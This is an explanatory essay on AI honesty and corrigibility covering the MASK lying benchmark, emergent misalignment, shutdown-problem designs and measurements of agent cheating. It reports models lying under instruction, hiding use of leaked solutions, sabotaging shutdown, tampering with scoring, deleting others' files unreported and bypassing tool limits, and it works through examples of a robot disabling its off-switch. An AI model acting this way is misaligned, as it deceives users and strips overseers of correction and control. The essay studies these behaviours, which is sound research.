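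To find out what a model believes about a claim, the researchers ask it about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Separately, they give the model a human-written prompt designed to pressure it into saying something false. Some of these prompts privately supply a fact and encourage the model to tell the user something different. Others are requests to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or to stand by a false statement the model has made.

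Another language model then identifies the answer each response implies, and a program compares the results. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. The benchmark scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts. The automatic labels matched human ones in 86.4% of 150 checks. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

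Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Ren and colleagues also ranked 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them, a rough stand-in for capability. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (Spearman rank correlation +87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

Part of the negative trend comes from how the honesty score works. It is the share of examples without a lie, so it counts evasive answers and examples where the model has no belief as honest. Suppose a weak model has a stable belief in half of the examples and lies in 60% of those, or 30% of all examples. A strong model that has a belief in 90% of the examples and lies in only half of those will lie in 45% of all examples, and so appear less honest. Larger models did have consistent beliefs more often. Other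 versions of the score give a slightly weaker but still negative correlation. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that scale had not made models more honest than to the claim that it had made them less honest.

Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to developers' design decisions and fine-tuning. They also found that models that assigned higher utility to honest acts than to dishonest ones tended to lie less. They measured these utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method.

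The clearest evidence that honesty can vary independently of competence comes from changing honesty within one model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it was running, which raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% without teaching it anything new about the world.

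MASK also misses some dishonesty, because it doesn't count leaving out the truth and checks each response against only one claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lie about something else in the same response, but describes this as less of a problem when comparing models.

### Does playing a part count as lying?

An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected to MASK on similar grounds, arguing that more capable models may be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. Their false statements would then show skill at following the prompt rather than an intention to deceive.

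Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out obvious role-play and fictional settings, but some prompts still directly request falsehoods. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on a private set of 500 examples, puts the share of such requests at 15% to 25% for most types of prompt and about half for disinformation prompts.

It helps to ask who would believe the false statement. If a user asks for a speech by a character who thinks the Moon landing was faked, and nobody else will read it, nobody is deceived. If a company asks for a press release with an invented safety record, a human writer who knowingly produced it would be helping the company deceive readers. The defence is weakest when the system's instructions contain the true fact and the model tells the user something else. Such cases make up 27% of Scale Labs' examples.

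If the objection is right about the remaining cases, the benchmark partly measures how models behave when obedience conflicts with honesty. Larger models could then be scoring lower on honesty because they are better at following instructions. That would change what we call the behaviour, but a model that says whatever its instructions imply still doesn't reliably say what it believes.

A low MASK score also does not mean that a model is skilled at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the secret impostor and found no statistically significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out.

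### Results from newer models

Newer models vary even more in honesty. On Scale Labs' ranking, scores run from about 42% to 96%, with Mistral Medium 3 at 42.6% and Claude Sonnet 4, using step-by-step reasoning, at 95.3%. Reasoning doesn't consistently raise scores. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 72.3% to 82.1%, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% on its lowest reasoning setting and 46.8% on its highest, a difference within the margin of error. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the coding model CWM and most of the models compared with it scored around 45%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

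*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports early results from seven newer models. Accuracy still rises with training computation. Most of the new models also fit the earlier trend, in which honesty falls as computation rises, but two are much more honest than that trend predicts, and both are at or near the top for accuracy. The report gives no figures, and outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into many of these models. If the finding holds up, highly capable models now include both honest and dishonest ones, as we would expect if competence leaves honesty free to vary.

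Honesty scores can also fall from one model to the next at the same company. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, had a lower rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to assert, for example, that aliens built the pyramids if its instructions pushed it to. In its written reasoning, it identified such claims as false but judged them to be "low-harm", so it was asserting things it did not believe.

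On other tests, the same model flattered users less than its predecessors did and was less likely to claim it had finished work that it hadn't. But when Anthropic gave it coding tasks with solutions left among the files, it used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A single honesty score hides these differences, because a model can avoid flattering users but still lie when instructed to and leave out facts that the user would want to know.

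### Does dishonesty spread to other conduct?

Even if competence doesn't make a system honest, honesty might be tied to its other dispositions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about their writer's intentions.

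One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to represent different kinds of character, and training on bad examples strengthens the bad characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for such characters inside four models. Training on harmful examples strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature directly could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and weakening one could return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

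Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether harmless false statements are enough to cause the effect. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the answers that were most wrong. General ability hardly changed. The model gave wrong answers when asked, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned higher probability to the right ones.

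In a second experiment, they trained the model on one false fact at a time, each about one of 12 recent news events. One set of training examples only asserted the false fact, while the other described a world in which it was true and what had followed from it. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it usually came to believe the falsehood. Among the models trained on bare assertions, the more strongly a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it tended to be (a correlation of 0.96). Training a model to assert what it doesn't believe therefore seems to cause more misalignment than training it to believe something false.

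That conclusion rests on 12 facts and mainly on one model. The two sets of examples also differed in wording, and bare assertions tended to do more harm even among models that still believed the truth to the same degree, so belief can't be the whole explanation. Measured rates of misalignment can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

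These experiments suggest that honesty and other good conduct are linked in existing models, at least in that damaging one can damage the other. Competence doesn't explain the link, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models kept their abilities while their conduct got worse. If the link comes from training on stories in which liars are usually villains, a model trained on different text might lie about one subject and behave well everywhere else.

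The link creates a risk that developers of current models can easily miss. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact sets, because nothing in them looks harmful. Developers also routinely train models on new facts that contradict what the models learned before. If a model learns to repeat a new fact without believing it, the training could have the same effect as teaching it to lie, even though the fact is true.

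## Obedience: understanding instructions and carrying them out

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to free up space on a shared disk without deleting anyone else's files. The agent has to work out what the manager means, including which files belong to other people. It then has to follow the instruction, even if deleting a colleague's files would be quicker. If the manager tells it to stop halfway, it has to stop, even if it is sure finishing would do no harm.

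### Understanding the instruction

A system that receives its tasks in words can't succeed at many different tasks without understanding the words. Suppose a test has eight equally likely tasks, and doing one rules out the others. A system that ignored its instructions would succeed one time in eight. Picking one task from eight takes 3 bits of information, and Fano's inequality implies that if a system succeeds 90% of the time, its behaviour must carry at least 2.25 of those bits.

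A system that gets its tasks through instructions in language must therefore understand those instructions to be competent. A chess program gets its task from its code, so it needs no language. As with world models, a system only has to understand what its tasks depend on. If no test involves a disk with other people's files on it, a system can pass every test without knowing whether "free up space" permits deleting those files.

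Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. Greater competence would remove failures caused by misunderstanding, but an agent that mentions a rule and then breaks it has probably understood it.

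### Instructions that cost the system nothing

Many instructions don't conflict with any of a system's goals. For example, an agent with no preference between French and English loses nothing by writing a report in French when asked.

Competence favours obedience to harmless instructions, because an agent that ignored them would fail most assigned tasks. But competence doesn't guarantee obedience. A developer could train a model to follow instructions only from people who know a password, and it would be as capable as any other model but useless to everyone else. A model could also obey during tests but not afterwards.

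Once an agent has a task, though, an instruction can conflict with that task. An order to stop is the clearest example, because stopping prevents the agent from finishing and, by the counting argument about shutdown, from doing most other things it might want to do.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues turned this conflict into a mathematical problem. Their agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, Uₙ, for its task, and another, Uₛ, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function that gives the agent reason to do five things, which *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists:

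- shut down if someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not cause anyone to press it
- make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too
- otherwise pursue its normal task

The obvious proposal is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose a factory robot expects 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. For 0.1 points' worth of effort, the robot can disconnect the button or trick someone into pressing it. Its choice depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

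| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disconnect it | Trick someone into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 14.9 |

The robot leaves the button alone only if the reward for shutting down is between about 9.7 and 10.1 points. If the factory then buys a machine that doubles the value of continuing, that reward becomes far too small, and the robot disconnects the button.

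Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives:

Uₛ + (expected Uₙ if nobody presses) − (expected Uₛ if somebody presses)

On average the two Uₛ terms cancel, so the robot expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Whatever the chance of a press, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 points and either kind of interference is worth 9.9.

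But the robot now evaluates every plan as if nobody will ever press the button. If the button's wire breaks and repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.1 points, the robot won't repair it. If leaving the button off a helper robot makes the helper slightly cheaper to build, the robot will leave it off. As *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* recounts, Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the requirement about new agents, and concluded that the problem remained wide open. *Human Control* points out that indifference makes an agent obey a shutdown instruction that reaches it, but doesn't ensure that people will be watching closely enough to give one.

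Indifference can even give the robot a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose the factory's output will be worth 5 or 15 with equal probability. The robot could rig an alarm so that people press the button whenever the output will be 5. The expected output if nobody presses is then 15, so the robot expects 15 points instead of 10, although the factory produces no more. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The robot's designers can avoid this by having it calculate what would have happened if nobody had pressed, instead of what to expect on learning that nobody did. The robot still has no reason to repair the button, however.

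It also matters when the agent's compensation is calculated. Carey considers a version that compensates the agent with whatever it expects once it is in a situation where someone can shut it down. If a robot expects 8 points once it is in the control room but 9 from a route that avoids the room, it will avoid the room, because the compensation doesn't cover the point it loses by going in. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

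Some ordinary learning methods have a similar effect without anyone designing them to. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so it ignores the possibility that someone will interrupt or change the agent. Armstrong showed that this ignorance is, in a certain sense, equivalent to indifference.

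### Does corrigibility go against goal-directed reasoning?

Yudkowsky thinks these failures have a common cause. In point 23 of *AGI Ruin*, he calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which chooses actions for their results. An agent good at finding ways to get coffee will notice that it can't bring it if it is switched off. He adds that some arguments against accepting correction may occur only to very intelligent systems, so tests on weaker ones could miss them.

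Point 24 distinguishes two approaches to building a safe AI. One is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to stop it. Yudkowsky thinks this is far too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is to build a system that wants something else but accepts correction. He considers this less hopeless, but compares it to teaching a system how addition works and then training it to answer 555 only when asked for 222 + 222. The system might give that answer in training, but would probably go back to 444 when it faced new problems.

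The comparison with arithmetic makes corrigibility look harder than it is. The system can check the answer 555 against other sums and find that it is wrong, but no fact contradicts a willingness to stop. Yudkowsky defends the orthogonality thesis, which implies that an agent could want to remain correctable as coherently as it could want paperclips. *AGI Ruin* itself says that none of its points is about what is impossible in principle.

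The comparison works better for an agent that wants only results and has a shutdown rule added. Such an agent could obey a rule against disconnecting the shutdown button and still persuade the operator to take a holiday, and a more capable agent will find more gaps like this. Greater competence therefore makes this kind of agent less corrigible, but a competent agent need not be of this kind. The larger models fit Yudkowsky's prediction only in their statements, which expressed dislike of severe changes to their values.

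### Can a nearly corrigible system improve itself?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility doesn't have to be perfect at the start. Suppose a system roughly wants to do what its overseers would like. Because the overseers would like to be able to find and correct its faults, the system will help them do so, tell them about problems they have missed, and try not to become less corrigible as it changes. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to corrigibility moves closer to it.

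This idea is attractive because the system's competence would help keep it safe. The main objection is that a system might preserve a flawed idea of correction. An agent that counts only signed orders as correction could protect its channel for receiving them while ignoring a technician who shouts at it to stop. Yudkowsky also expects that fast gains in capability could break many safety properties at once.

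A simple model shows how speed could matter. Suppose each upgrade gives a system 20 new faults, and people then repair some of its faults with the system's help. The more faults the system has, the less it helps, so people repair 80% of them when there are 20 but only 40% when there are 60. If the number of faults just after an upgrade starts below about 72, it settles at about 28 over later upgrades. If it starts higher, it grows until the system no longer helps at all. If each upgrade adds more than 25 faults, the number keeps growing wherever it starts, so there is no basin.

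These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, the model suggests that Christiano could be right about slow improvement and Yudkowsky could also be right about fast improvement.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley narrows the shutdown problem to two requirements, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it must not try to prevent or cause a press. Thornley proved that agents who meet several innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press. One of these conditions is that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and he proposes dropping it.

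Thornley's agents prefer one possible future to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent prefers making ten paperclips in a day to making nine in a day, but has no preference between making ten in a day and three in an hour. In a 2025 paper, he proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

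Suppose that a robot will make 3 paperclips if someone shuts it down early and 10 otherwise, and that both are equally likely. By spending one paperclip's worth of wire, it can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%:

| | If shut down early | If not | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 |
| Obstruct it | 2 | 9 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 |

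An ordinary maximizer obstructs the shutdown button. Thornley's agent does not, because it compares 3 with 2 and 10 with 9 and finds that obstruction is worse in both cases.

Thornley's agent, unlike one with utility indifference, will still prepare for being shut down. For example, suppose backing up its work raises its output after an early shutdown from 3 to 6 but reduces its output otherwise from 10 to 9. An agent with utility indifference compares only the 10 and the 9, so it doesn't make the backup. Thornley's agent, if it gives both cases equal weight, values the backup at 7.5 and the alternative at 6.5, so it does.

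His agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, but it may avoid shutdown as a side effect of doing something else that benefits it. Suppose obstructing the shutdown button also gave a robot built this way better tools, so that it made 4 paperclips in a short run and 11 in a long one. It would then obstruct the button. The robot also ignores how likely each run length is, so it plans badly when one length is very unlikely. Designers must also make sure that only a real shutdown counts as a shorter run. If being hit by a car counted too, the robot would have no reason to stay out of traffic.

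*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions the requirement that an agent always avoid causing its own shutdown. If an agent discovered that its actions would lead to catastrophe, we would want it to ask people to stop it. The paper therefore drops this requirement and only requires agents to respond properly to shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

### Recent designs with proofs

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could refuse all changes to its goal without penalty. It then receives rewards based on those predictions even though it accepts the changes, so it gains nothing by resisting. The transformation meets four of the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and an extension covers new agents. Unlike the robot in the Off-Switch Game, the agent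 doesn't have to start with the right goal.

In another design, which Nayebi published in 2025, an agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing its task. Because of this order, no reward from the task can outweigh an order to stop. But in an uncertain world, every action may have some tiny effect on whether the switch stays available. The agent could then spend all its time guarding the switch instead of doing its task, unless the designers set a threshold below which such effects don't count.

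These proofs refute the claim that no goal-directed agent could accept correction, but they don't show that training will produce an agent that does. *AGI Ruin* argues in point 17 that developers have no general method for giving a system a particular aim or checking that it has that aim. Like the robot that sought red apples, a language model trained on Hudson's rewards might learn to pursue a goal that only matched those rewards during training.

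A competent mind, then, may or may not accept correction. Competence works against this acceptance, or corrigibility, in agents that care only about results, so developers can't expect corrigibility to appear by itself as their systems improve.

### What obedience costs when people make mistakes

An obedient system carries out bad orders as well as good ones. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell proved that if a person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences and acts on them can do better than one that does exactly as it is told.

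Suppose Omar always enjoys tea more than coffee, but he orders while half asleep and asks for the wrong one 20% of the time. An obedient robot brings the better drink on 80% of days. A robot that remembers his orders and brings whichever drink he has ordered most often would be right 90% of the time after three orders and 98% after nine. By then, it would be disobeying about one order in five, and Omar would be better off as a result.

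The advantage depends on the robot having the right model of Omar. Suppose he prefers coffee on the 30% of days when he has a headache and tea otherwise, but the robot's model leaves out headaches. Omar still orders the drink he prefers 80% of the time, so the obedient robot is right that often too. Tea makes up 62% of his orders, so the other robot learns to bring tea every day and is right only 70% of the time.

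Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when its list of what might matter to a person leaves out something the person cares about than when the list includes something irrelevant. They also note that if the list is complete, some set of preferences will make the person's first order sensible. A robot that disagrees with the first order should therefore conclude that its list is probably incomplete and go back to obeying. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should sometimes use their own judgement but err on the side of obedience.

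This is good advice for everyday orders. Orders to stop are different, because people need them most when the robot's model is wrong in a way the robot can't detect. Bringing Omar a drink he didn't want does little harm, but if a system wrongly overrules a shutdown, people may lose the ability to correct it. A designer could therefore let a system question ordinary instructions but make it accept every legitimate order to stop. This would lead to some unnecessary shutdowns.

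### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published measurements of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

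| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Capability could explain part of this spread, because an agent that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. If two agents cheat on 40% of the tasks they can't otherwise finish, and one can finish 95% of tasks while the other can finish 50%, their cheating rates will be 2% and 20%, even though the first is no more obedient. A very weak agent, though, might fail to find the shortcut and so not cheat.

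The newest models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than some of their predecessors, but they differ in both training and capability, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon are all among the most capable public models, yet Neon's cheating rate is ten times Astra's. This suggests something other than capability matters, perhaps how each company trains its models to behave.

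Small differences in the table mean little. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But chance can't explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Measuring how much of that gap comes from capability would require comparing models on tasks they can all finish honestly, or training one model in several ways while keeping its capability constant.

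Earlier models show that high capability doesn't prevent cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get around the rules, in some cases by doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked".

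Refusing to shut down is a more direct but rarer failure of corrigibility. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. It is unclear from this figure whether o3 was trying to stay on for its own sake or only to finish its task.

### The same models in different company

Experiments that change an agent's circumstances avoid the problem of comparing different models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

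When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, and the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as with an empty record. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

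Seeing a cheat doesn't change a model's capability much, so these differences show that the same competence can go with very different rates of cheating. They also make a single score for each model less informative, because a model that rarely cheats alone may often cheat in a team.

Some of these agents may have thought they were obeying. If a manager says that work passing the tests will be accepted, and then accepts a colleague's trick, an employee could reasonably conclude that the trick is allowed. But Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and that excuse doesn't apply to them.

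### Working around a restriction

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described four categories of unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and the company's own use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

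The URL-shortening cases are a good example of competence without obedience. Getting around a limit takes more skill than stopping at it, because the agent has to notice the limit and find a way past it. But a limit on a tool isn't quite the same as an instruction, and an agent could treat it as a technical fault. Training can encourage this if it rewards finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them.

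A score that counts only finished tasks can make obedient agents look less competent. Suppose an agent could finish all of 100 tasks, but five of them only by getting around a restriction. An obedient version would finish 95. The developer will see obedience as a 5% loss of capability and may train it away. Scoring a justified stop as a success would remove that incentive.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. The collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

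Developers can also block an agent's actions from outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This works even if the agent would otherwise continue, as long as the classifier detects the attempt.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened for public consultation in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the code would have stopped at the limits that Claude evaded. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns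 mount*.

The draft code treats obedience as a design choice, which fits the evidence that competence doesn't produce obedience. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, so it isn't evidence of how well a written ranking can be turned into a disposition. A useful test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the code and one without, and give both tasks they can finish only by breaking a rule.
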